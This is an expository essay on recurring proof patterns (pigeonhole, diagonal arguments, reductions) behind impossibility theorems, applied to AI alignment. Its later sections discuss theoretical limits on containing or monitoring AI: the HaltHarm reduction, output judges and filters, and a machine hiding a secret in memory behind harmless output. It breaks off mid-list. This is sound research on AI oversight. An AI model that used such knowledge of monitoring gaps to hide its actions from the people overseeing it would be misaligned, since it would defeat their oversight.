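# Recurring proof patterns behind impossibility theorems relevant to AI alignment

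## What an impossibility theorem claims and what a proof pattern is

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing in a stated class meets every requirement on a stated list. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule of a certain kind satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of no-go theorems in quantum theory, defines one as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption must be given up.

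AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them, now has a fair number of impossibility theorems. They concern whether anyone can check that a program is safe, whether people's behaviour reveals what they want, whether many people's preferences fit into one goal, and whether a risk score can be fair to two groups at once. The subjects differ widely, but the proofs reuse a small number of arguments. A reader who knows the argument can often tell in advance which assumptions a theorem will need and which change to them would avoid the impossibility.

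### The parts of an impossibility theorem

File compression gives a small but complete example. A lossless compressor turns each file into another file in such a way that a second program can recover the original exactly. Nandakumar (2017), in *Introduction to Lossless Compression*, defines it as a one-to-one function on strings of bits, which means that no two files get the same output. The theorem is that, for any length n of at least one bit, no lossless compressor shortens every file of n bits. The proof takes three lines:

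1. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits.
2. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 files with fewer than n bits, counting the empty file.
3. A compressor that shortened every n-bit file would therefore give two of them the same output, and no program could then tell which one was the original.

With three-bit files, for instance, eight files have to fit into seven shorter ones.

The *class of objects* in this theorem is all functions from files to files, which includes every possible compression program. The two *requirements* are that the function is one-to-one and that it shortens every n-bit file. The *quantifiers* are the words "no", "every" and "some", and their order matters. For every compressor there is some file that it fails to shorten, but which file depends on the compressor. Any given file of two bits or more can be shortened by some compressor, such as one that stores that file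 as a single bit. Turing's theorem has the same order of quantifiers, since each proposed checker fails on some program, and different checkers may fail on different programs.

The *conclusion* is only that the requirements cannot all hold together. How often a compressor fails needs a separate calculation. Nandakumar shows that at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 of the n-bit files can lose k bits or more, so fewer than one file in 512 can lose ten bits or more. Compression is still useful in practice because the files people keep, such as English text and source code, are a tiny and very regular fraction of all possible files. Matt Might's *Impossibly good compression* gives the extreme case, in which the only files that ever turn up are 000 and 101, and a program can store them as 0 and 1. That program drops the requirement to work on every file, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

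An impossibility theorem therefore leaves a choice about what to give up. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues for reading no-go theorems this way, using the example of a forest service that wants a democratic procedure for combining people's views and learns from Arrow's theorem that none exists. Researchers have responded to Arrow's result by changing the background assumptions, modifying the goal or questioning the whole framework, and giving up on fair procedures has been the least popular response. This seems the right way to read most theorems about AI too, although a guarantee that covers every case may be harder to give up there. Users of compression never needed to shrink every file, but someone who has to defend a system against an attacker may well need a guarantee for every input, because the attacker chooses the input.

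### A proof as an argument with slots

The three-line proof does not depend on files. It still works if we replace the n-bit files with any collection of objects, the shorter files with any smaller collection of labels, and decompression with any need to tell the objects apart. A proof pattern is an argument like this one, whose steps stay the same when the objects and requirements change, provided they meet stated conditions. Here the condition is that there are fewer labels than objects, and mathematicians call the pattern the pigeonhole principle.

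Might uses it several times. Some vendors say their program shrinks every file above a minimum size of b bits. Might points out that there are twice as many files of b + 1 bits as there are files of b bits to map them onto. A reader suggested storing a file as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. There are more files than fingerprints, so some files share a fingerprint.

A proof pattern is worth naming if it is fairly specific but still fits more than one proof. "Assume the opposite and derive a contradiction" fits nearly every impossibility proof but explains none of them, while a pattern so detailed that it fits only one proof just restates that proof.

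A proof pattern can be described by its inputs, its method, its conclusion, and the conditions under which it fails. For the pigeonhole principle, the inputs are a collection of objects and a smaller set of labels. Counting both shows that two objects must share a label, but not which two. The argument fails if the objects that occur in practice are few enough for the labels, or if some loss is acceptable, as it is with compressed photographs.

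### Lynch's hundred proofs

Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, has already tried to sort impossibility proofs by the ideas they use. She worked on proofs from distributed computing, the study of many programs that run side by side and coordinate through messages or shared memory. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) describes a plan to read and sort all of the field's impossibility proofs in a couple of weeks. She counted more than a hundred and had to settle for an incomplete survey.

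Lynch found that all of them rest on a single idea, which she calls the limitation of local knowledge. Each running program, or process, acts only on the information that reaches it. If that information is the same in two runs of the system, the process behaves the same way in both. To prove a task impossible, one looks for two runs in which some process receives the same information but the task requires different behaviour.

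The earliest case in her survey is a result from the 1970s by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard. Two processes compete for one resource and communicate through a single shared variable. They must never use the resource at the same time, and each must get a fair turn. Cremers and Hibbard found a solution using three values for the variable and proved that two are too few. By the pigeonhole principle, a variable with only two values must hold the same value in many different situations. Some of these situations require incompatible actions. For example, process 1 may be in the same state and read the same value in two situations, while process 2 is using the resource in one and has no interest in it in the other. Process 1 cannot tell these situations apart, but it must wait in the first and eventually go ahead in the second.

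A later proof, by Michael Fischer, Lynch and Michael Merritt, shows a pattern whose slots are easy to see. Three processes p, q and r must agree on a value, 0 or 1, even though one of them may be faulty and send anything. If the working processes all start with the same value, they must settle on that value. Suppose some program for p, q and r achieves this. We can then take two copies of each process and join the six in a ring, in the order p₀, q₀, r₀, p₁, q₁, r₁, where the subscript is the starting value.

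- The neighbours p₀ and q₀ receive messages that a faulty r could have sent them in a system of three. Both started with 0, so both must output 0.
- By the same reasoning, with p as the faulty process, q₁ and r₁ must output 1.
- But r₁ and p₀ are also neighbours, and their messages are ones that a faulty q could have sent, so they must agree. One has output 1 and the other 0.

Researchers had already proved limits of this kind for individual problems, using a special-case argument for each. Lynch (2025) recalls in the retrospective *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that the ring construction covered five of these problems, including clock synchronisation.

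Besides the one general idea, the 1989 survey lists ten techniques, including pigeonhole, scenario, chain and symmetry arguments. Lynch guesses at the end that "maybe there are only six ideas" behind the hundred proofs. Fich and Ruppert (2003) extended the collection in *Hundreds of impossibility results for distributed computing*, and Attiya and Ellen (2014), in *Indistinguishability*, describe unsolvability proofs in general as proofs that processes cannot obtain the knowledge they need. One idea can cover the whole field because every distributed system has the same weakness. No single weakness of that kind underlies the theorems about AI, so they probably follow several patterns.

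Lynch also has a good example of a theorem that depends on a seemingly technical assumption. With Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete, she proved that no protocol with a limited stock of packet headers, the labels that tell packets apart, can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. The proof also assumed that in the best case a bounded number of packets is enough to deliver each message. Hagit Attiya and three colleagues then showed that the theorem fails without this assumption. Their protocol is useless in practice, but it works with finitely many headers by using more and more packets for later messages.

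### Sorting the theorems about AI

A few technical concepts recur in impossibility theorems about AI. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what the model writes next. A *reward function* assigns a number to situations and actions, and researchers use it to represent goals. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model using a reward function learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

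*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between outputs to train a reward model, and then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the usual link between comparisons and rewards, in which a person prefers output A to output B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

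Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville have done for AI something like what Lynch did for distributed computing. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty theorems and conjectures and sort them by mechanism into five categories:

- *Deduction* covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute with certainty.
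- *Indistinguishability* covers cases where the process that produced the data has destroyed information, so that no amount of data brings it back.
- *Induction* covers cases where a finite amount of data leaves too many models open, although more data might help.
- *Tradeoffs* are conflicts between several things one would like to have in full.
- *Intractability* is about tasks that are possible in principle but cost too much time, memory or other resources.

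They trace all five to a mismatch in size between two collections. The compression theorem is the simplest example. The idea fits tradeoffs less well, since "size" there means little more than that no option is best on every count.

Four patterns account for the theorems of most interest to alignment, and they land in three of the five categories.

| Pattern | What the proof does | A result it gives | Category in Brcic and Yampolskiy |
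|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | Builds an object that does the opposite of what a checker predicts for it | No program decides, for every program, whether it halts | Deduction |
| Underdetermination | Exhibits different hypotheses that produce the same evidence | Behaviour alone does not fix a person's preferences | Indistinguishability |
| Pivotal voter | Changes ballots one at a time until one voter's change flips the group's ranking | Arrow's theorem | Tradeoffs |
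| Averaging over base rates | Compares averages across groups in which different shares have the predicted property | Fairness measures for risk scores conflict | Tradeoffs |

The last two rows share a category, but their proofs have almost nothing in common. One moves through a sequence of elections, the other is arithmetic with averages, and understanding one doesn't help with the other. In the tradeoffs category, then, Brcic and Yampolskiy are sorting results by the form of their conclusions. This helps readers know what kind of limit to expect, but it is less useful for finding a way around that limit, because the ways around it depend on the steps of the proof.

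Brcic and Yampolskiy found some theorems in the collection too specific to be of much use and others dependent on unstated assumptions. One example is the claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do. According to them, its proof relies on a definition of superhuman intelligence that it never gives, and it leaves room for predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They also conclude that the deductive results rule out only guarantees of 100 percent, while probabilistic assurance remains possible. This is the same distinction as the earlier one between "some file" and "most files". How much probabilistic assurance helps depends on the setting. An adversary looks for the rare bad case, and Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves describe safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary.

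### Two meanings of "trivial"

People use the word "trivial" for two quite different complaints about an impossibility theorem, and compression illustrates both.

Some impossibility theorems leave only *trivial solutions*, objects that meet the requirements in a way nobody wanted. For example, a lossless compressor can avoid lengthening any file by copying every file unchanged, but no compressor that meets this requirement can shorten a file. It maps the files of at most n bits one-to-one into that same finite set, so its outputs fill the whole set. Since this holds for every n, every file keeps its length. The theorem is still useful because it implies that any lossless compressor that shortens some files must lengthen others. Arrow's theorem has the same form, since only dictatorships satisfy his other conditions.

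Suppose someone argues that no compressor shortens every file because nothing is shorter than the empty file. The argument is correct, but it has nothing to do with compression. Its result is a *trivial theorem*, one whose conclusion is already contained in its assumptions or which has no particular bearing on its stated subject. The counting proof avoids this problem by fixing a file length of at least one bit.

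Lynch ran into both problems while writing requirements for shared resources. If the system must keep granting a resource but users need not return it, the task is impossible for an uninteresting reason. If the system may stop processes from requesting the resource, a system that blocks every request meets the requirements. She reports that avoiding both problems usually took several rounds of revision.

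With AI, the mistake is harder to spot because the subject sounds so specific. Yampolskiy has argued that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence, using a self-referential argument like those Gödel made famous in logic. He and Brcic note in their survey that the proof concerns strict control, in which the system carries out expressed desires literally, and that it works equally well for any sufficiently complex agent. So it also shows that nobody has perfect control of this kind over another person or over themselves.

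## Diagonal arguments from Cantor to the halting problem

A diagonal argument builds an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used one in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are larger than others. The pigeonhole principle is no help there, because it compares two finite numbers. Cantor's construction already works on a table with three rows:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
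|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal entries are 0, 1, 0. Swapping 0 and 1 gives the row 1, 0, 1, which is missing from the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2. Adding it as a fourth row doesn't complete the table, because the table then also needs a fourth column, and the longer diagonal gives another missing row.

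Counting is enough to show that a table of three rows is missing one, since there are eight possible rows of three digits. The diagonal argument doesn't depend on the table's size, so it also works for infinite tables. Given any infinite list S₀, S₁, S₂, … of sets of whole numbers, we can make a table whose entry in row a and column x is 1 if x belongs to Sₐ and 0 if it doesn't. The flipped diagonal describes the set of all numbers n that do not belong to Sₙ. This set is not on the list, so no list contains every set of whole numbers.

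The diagonal is only the most convenient choice of entries. As Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, the argument only has to change at least one entry in every row, so any scheme that gives each row its own column works.

### Lawvere's theorem

In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted as Lawvere 2006), William Lawvere showed that the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski all follow from one theorem about fixed points. A fixed point of a map α is a value y such that α(y) = y. Lawvere used category theory, and Yanofsky restated the theorem with ordinary sets and functions.

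Let T be a set of labels that serve for both rows and columns, and let Y be the set of possible entries. Write f(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. Each row is then a function from T to Y. The theorem is that if every function from T to Y appears as a row of f, then every map from Y to itself has a fixed point. The proof is short:

1. Take any map α from Y to itself, and define g(x) = α(f(x, x)). This is the diagonal with α applied to each entry.
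2. Since g is a function from T to Y, it appears as some row a. So f(a, x) = g(x) for every x.
3. Set x = a. Then f(a, a) = g(a) = α(f(a, a)), so f(a, a) is a fixed point of α.

Cantor's argument uses the contrapositive of the same theorem. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s whose rows and columns are indexed by the same set can contain every possible row.

The forward direction of the theorem is of little use for ordinary sets. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) shows that the theorem's assumption then holds only if Y has exactly one element, since any larger set has a map without a fixed point. The forward direction becomes useful when the functions are restricted, for example to those a program can compute. The proof needs only one row of the table, the one for g. A diagonal argument therefore works exactly when the flipped diagonal belongs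 to the class of functions in the table.

### The halting problem

For the halting problem, the rows are programs and the columns are the texts of programs, because one program can take the text of another as input. The entry in row a and column x is 1 if program a halts on input x, and 0 if it runs forever. The flipped diagonal g has a 1 for exactly those programs that run forever on their own text. By Cantor's argument, g is not a row, so no program halts on exactly the inputs where g has a 1. This is true whether or not there is a way to check for halting.

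Now suppose there is a checker, a program that always correctly determines whether a given program halts on a given input. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) use such a checker as a subroutine in a new program q. Given a program p, q runs the checker to find out whether p halts on its own text. If p halts, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts. The row for q is therefore g. When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it doesn't halt, so the checker cannot exist. The proof uses the checker only to build a program whose row is the flipped diagonal.

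Hamkins and Nenu found neither this theorem nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, although he is usually credited with the theorem. Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He called a program *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits, and proved that no program can recognise the circle-free ones. His argument is close to Cantor's. If a program could recognise them, another program could use it to list all the circle-free programs and print a number by flipping the nth digit of the nth program's output, for each n. This new program would be circle-free and so would be on the list, but its output would differ from that of every program on the list.

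Recognising circle-free programs is strictly harder than recognising halting ones, so this result alone does not prove that the halting problem is undecidable. But Turing then proved that no program can determine whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. This problem is almost the same as halting, because we can alter any program to print a special symbol just before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to credit Turing, with that qualification.

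### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical way to check whether a text is a proof. F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it proves at least one of the two for every sentence in its language. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that no consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic is complete.

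Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that sentences about numbers can also describe formulas and proofs. The step that produces self-reference is the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A(code of D)". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* comes down to three steps:

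1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. This is a mechanical operation, and F has enough arithmetic to represent it.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "A is true of d(x)", and let k be the code of B.
3. Let D be the sentence B(k). By definition, d(k) is the code of B(k), which is D. So F proves that D is equivalent to A(code of D).

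A puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine, which Yanofsky uses, does the same in English. Writing the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" after its own quotation produces a sentence that refers to itself without a word like "this" or "I".

In Lawvere's scheme, the entry in row a and column x is the sentence we get by putting the code of formula x into formula a. The map α turns a sentence S into the sentence A(code of S). The formula B is the row for the flipped diagonal, and D is the fixed point, though D and α(D) are only provably equivalent in F, not equal.

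The weakening needs some care. Yanofsky treats provably equivalent formulas as one object, but Higuchi shows that this doesn't work for their codes. Two equivalent formulas can have different codes n and m, and then "x = n" is true of n but false of m. Working with the codes directly, as above, avoids the problem.

To prove Gödel's theorem, let A(x) be "F has no proof of the sentence with code x". The lemma then gives a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "F has no proof of G".

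- Suppose F proves G. F has enough arithmetic to verify any particular proof, so it also proves that G has a proof. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so F is inconsistent.
- Suppose F proves the negation of G. Then F proves that G has a proof. If F is consistent, no such proof exists, so F has proved a false claim that a number with a certain checkable property exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that consistency alone is enough for the first case, but the second also needs the assumption that F proves no false claims of this kind. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this assumption by replacing G with a more complicated sentence.

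| Step | Cantor | Halting problem | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | Sets on a list | Programs | Formulas with one variable |
| Entry in row a, column x | 1 if x is in set a | 1 if program a halts on the text of x | Formula a with the code of x put in |
| Flip | Swap 0 and 1 | Swap 0 and 1 | Replace S by "F has no proof of S" |
| Reason the flipped diagonal would be a row | The list contains every set | A checker could serve as a subroutine | F can represent substitution and proof |
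| Result | The list is incomplete | There is no checker | The sentence G exists |

Incompleteness also follows from the halting problem without a self-referential sentence. Suppose F proves only true statements, and proves every true statement of the form "program a never halts on its own text". We could then find out whether a halts on its own text by running it while searching through all the proofs in F. Eventually, either a would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. This method would decide every case that q relies on, which is impossible, so F must miss some true statement of this form. Sayed Ahmed (2018), in *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective*, derives a version of Gödel's theorem in essentially this way. The argument shows less about which sentence F misses, but it does show that a system without this gap would amount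 to a halting checker.

### Contradictions and useful fixed points

The flip in the last column of the table has a fixed point, which Gödel uses in his proof. The flips in the other two columns have no fixed point, so the assumption about the rows must be false. Lawvere's theorem covers both cases. It shows that if the flipped diagonal is a row, the flip has a fixed point, so when the flip has no fixed point, the flipped diagonal cannot be a row.

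Provability and truth show the difference within a single system. F can express "F has no proof of S", so the diagonal lemma gives this operation a fixed point. If F also had a formula for truth, it could express "S is not true", and some sentence would be provably equivalent to its own negation. If F is consistent, it has no such sentence and therefore no formula for truth. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem. Lawvere used it to derive Gödel's theorem. If F were complete, its formula for provability would also be a formula for truth, so F cannot be both consistent and complete.

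Programs have useful fixed points too. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for every computable way h of rewriting programs, some program e does the same thing as its rewritten version h(e), though their texts may differ. For example, if we number all programs and let h add 1 to the number, no number stays the same, but some two consecutive programs compute the same function. If h turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, the fixed point is a program that prints its own text.

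The recursion theorem also gives another proof that no halting checker exists. If one did, we could write an h that turns every halting program into one that loops and every looping program into one that halts. No program would then do the same as its rewritten version, which contradicts the theorem. Yanofsky uses the same argument to prove Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to other properties of what programs compute. Applying the diagonal lemma to a different formula leads to Löb's theorem. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) compares Gödel's theorem with Arrow's.

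### What the argument needs

For a contradiction, a diagonal argument needs:

- objects that can take their own descriptions as input, as programs can take program texts and formulas can take codes;
- a class closed under the flipping step, so that reading off the diagonal and flipping it gives another member of the class;
- a flip with no fixed point.

*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) stresses that a shared diagonal step needs conditions that make it valid in each setting. The diagonal step itself takes three lines, so most of the work in a new application is showing that these conditions hold. Someone who wants to avoid the impossibility should also examine these conditions.

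### Allowing "undefined" as an answer

An interpreter is a program that takes any program e and input x and returns whatever e would return on x. Interpreters exist, although a diagonal argument seems to rule them out. Let d be a program that takes the text of a program x, uses the interpreter to run x on that text, and returns 1 minus the result. When d is run on its own text, it should return 1 minus what it returns.

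The program d never returns anything, because it starts the interpreter, which runs d, which starts the interpreter again, without end. "Undefined" is a fixed point of the flip, since 1 minus an undefined value is undefined. Interpreters are therefore possible, and programmers use them daily. The argument does rule out a program that always returns an answer and whose rows include every 0-or-1 function that some always-halting program computes.

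A third answer avoids the contradiction only if the flip cannot change it to another answer. One common reply to the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", is that the sentence is meaningless and so neither true nor false. Yanofsky answers with the sentence "this sentence is false or meaningless", which is true if it is meaningless. This flip sends "true" to "false" and both other values to "true", so it has no fixed point. A halting checker would similarly let programs change the third answer, because d could detect that the interpreter will run forever and return 0 instead, which would restore the contradiction.

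### Allowing probabilities

If the answers are probabilities, the flip sends p to 1 − p, which has a fixed point at one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this fixed point to let programs predict programs like themselves. The oracle is an imagined device that takes a program M and a threshold q. It returns 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above q, and 0 if the probability is below q. If the probability is exactly q, it may return either value at random. M may itself use the oracle.

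A program can use the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then output the opposite of the reply. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, and the reply would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that threshold the oracle may reply at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a fair coin toss is the only consistent reply.

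Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can handle all such questions, and apply it to Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic players who could each predict the other perfectly would have no consistent way to play. Players who use the oracle choose at random and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

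*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that the random replies remove enough information that no program can use such an oracle to decide halting. No program can compute the oracle either. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right values, with no signal that they have settled.

Probabilities do not remove every contradiction. Every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, including the flip from p to 1 − p, but a discontinuous map may have none. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives an example in which someone must assign a probability to the claim "you will assign this claim less than 80 percent at 10 am tomorrow". If the person's probability at that time is below 80 percent, the claim is true and the probability should have been 100 percent. Otherwise, the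 claim is false and the probability should have been 0.

*Logical Induction* (2016) deals with such claims over time, using a procedure that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence that is true exactly if the procedure's probability for it on day n is below p. The procedure's probabilities for these sentences then converge to p. On any single day its probability is far from the truth value, but it makes no steady error in one direction that anyone could exploit.

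### Restricting the class

Suppose a programming language allows a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in the language halts, so a checker that always returns "halts" is correct. The flipped diagonal, which runs program x on its own text and returns a different answer, is still easy to compute, but no program in the language can compute it. The language therefore cannot express its own interpreter, because a program could then compute the flipped diagonal by calling the interpreter and changing its answer. Sayed Ahmed proves a general result of this kind, in which the table that lists the sets in a class lies outside the class.

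The same applies to Gödel's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication. It is complete, and a program can decide which of its sentences are true. The elementary theory of the real numbers has both addition and multiplication, and it is also complete and decidable. Neither theory can represent all the coding, substitution and proof checking that Gödel's argument needs.

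A different restriction excludes the flip itself, the map that swaps 0 and 1. If we order 0 below 1 and allow only maps whose output never decreases when the input increases, the only maps from {0, 1} to itself that remain are the two constant maps and the identity, and all three have fixed points. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain in this way why logics without negation can avoid the paradoxes.

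Higuchi describes a large class of this kind whose table contains every permitted row. Its objects are sets of whole numbers, and each number codes an instruction of the form "output n once the input contains these numbers". For example, the set {14, 98} codes the instructions "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". It gives {4, 7} when applied to {1, 2}, and {4} when applied to itself. Any set can serve as a program or as an input, and every map that such instructions can describe has a fixed point. However, no instruction can depend on a number being absent from the input. "Output 7 unless the input contains 1" is not allowed, because adding 1 to the input would then remove 7 from the output.

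## Limits on checking programs and on error-free language models

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the impossibility from halting to almost every other question about what a program does. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. For example, returning the square of the input is a semantic property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not. Rice showed that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is *undecidable*, which means that no checker gives the right answer in finite time for every program.

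The proof is a *reduction*, a computable translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. Here it translates halting into the property in question:

1. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property, and a checker for one also serves for the other.)
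2. Some other program, b, has the property.
3. Given any program a and input i, write a program t that first runs a on i, ignores the result, and then does whatever b would do.
4. If a halts on i, then t behaves exactly like b and has the property. If a runs forever, so does t, which therefore lacks the property.
5. A checker for the property could therefore find out whether a halts on i by examining t.

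The proof needs no new diagonal argument, because the halting theorem already contains one. But the reduction adds two conditions. First, the property must depend only on inputs and outputs, so that the time t spends on a makes no difference. Second, the programs the checker has to handle must include t for every choice of a and i. This is a *richness assumption*, meaning it assumes that a class contains every member the proof needs. Most of the dispute over what Rice's theorem means for AI is about these two conditions.

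### Checking for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a reduction of this kind to argue that containing a superintelligent AI is impossible. Suppose a program called Harm could determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people. Another program, HaltHarm, takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something that harms people. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. A containment program, as they define it, blocks any program that would do harm and lets any other program run. It would have to determine which programs do harm, so it cannot exist either.

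*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes an operation that harms people. These assumptions are too weak for the conclusion. A program that can simulate any machine but never uses the harmful operation satisfies both, and reading it is enough to see that it is harmless. The reduction applies only to systems whose harmfulness depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. HaltHarm meets this condition. It is also a single program whose input varies, so the proof does show that some individual programs are impossible to check across all their inputs.

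The result also depends on how containment is defined. A guard that blocks every program prevents all harm, but the definition excludes it because it also blocks harmless programs. Another guard could let HaltHarm run and stop it when it reaches the harmful operation. This prevents the harm without predicting anything, provided the guard can recognise the operation. Recognising it is easy if the harm is deleting a file and much harder if the harm is a persuasive lie.

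Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs and rejected the idea. They thought formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, was possible only for highly restricted programs. They expected a superintelligence to need a programming language that can express any computation and to take the state of the world as input.

### Properties that depend on how a program works

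The same paper also applies Rice's theorem directly to conclude that no program can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, so we may not even know when such machines have arrived. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, rejects this use of the theorem. Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, which Fox distinguishes from *traits*, which are sets of machines. A trait is semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. Having exactly ten states, for example, is a syntactic trait that some machines have and others lack, and a program can check it by counting.

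Fox suspects that the traits people care about are syntactic. A version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would compute the same function as the real one, but people might hesitate to call it intelligent. If a self-driving bus has one second to choose among three bad trajectories, a slow decision may lead to the worst of them. Containment can depend on more than the output. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same output as a harmless machine, but anyone able to watch its memory would learn the secret. Fox grants that Rice's theorem applies if harm depends only on the output, as it does in the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues.

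Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the checker is still impossible, because syntactic traits can be undecidable too. Suppose we make the memory condition precise by requiring that a certain string never appear in the machine's memory. We can write a program that runs program a on input i, encoding its work so that the string cannot appear, and then writes the string. This program breaks the rule exactly when a halts on i. This is essentially the problem Turing studied in 1936 of whether a program ever prints a given symbol.

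It is also impossible to check in general whether a program meets a time limit on inputs of every length. Consider a program that, on an input of length n, runs a on i for n steps. If a has halted by then, the program keeps running until it exceeds the limit. Otherwise it answers at once. If the limit leaves enough time for the n steps, the program meets it on every input if and only if a never halts on i, so a general way to check time limits would solve the halting problem.

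Where Rice's theorem doesn't apply, proving undecidability requires a separate reduction, which may be just as short. HaltHarm is one such reduction, and Fox's objection doesn't affect it. Fox seems right that the question remains open for intelligence, since nobody has defined it precisely enough for a proof in either direction.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can check an arbitrary AI, and propose building only systems that are certain to halt. They assume a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects an output for a given input. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. The checker can therefore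 decide whether the judge approves every output, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Knowing that a program always halts does not make its other properties decidable unless its inputs are also limited, though Melo and colleagues write at one point as if it did. For example, given any program a and input i, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and gives a bad answer if a has halted by then and a good one otherwise. The second program always halts, but all its answers are good exactly when a never halts on i, which no algorithm can decide in general.

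Their other proposal avoids the exhaustive check. The judge runs alongside the model, and whenever it rejects an output, a filter substitutes one that it approves. As long as the model halts, every output of the combined system passes the judge, whatever the model is like. The hard part is then building a judge that captures what people actually want. The guarantee also covers only single outputs. An agent that calls the model in a loop may never stop, and the judge does not check the sequence as a whole, so Melo and colleagues would also limit the number of steps.

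### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the shift to all finite systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite systems don't escape undecidability, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem is that no program can list exactly the *first-order sentences* that are true in every *finite structure*. First-order sentences describe relations between objects using words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects together with the relations between them.

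The proof is another reduction from halting. For any machine M, we can write a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M:

- The moments of time and the squares of the tape come in order.
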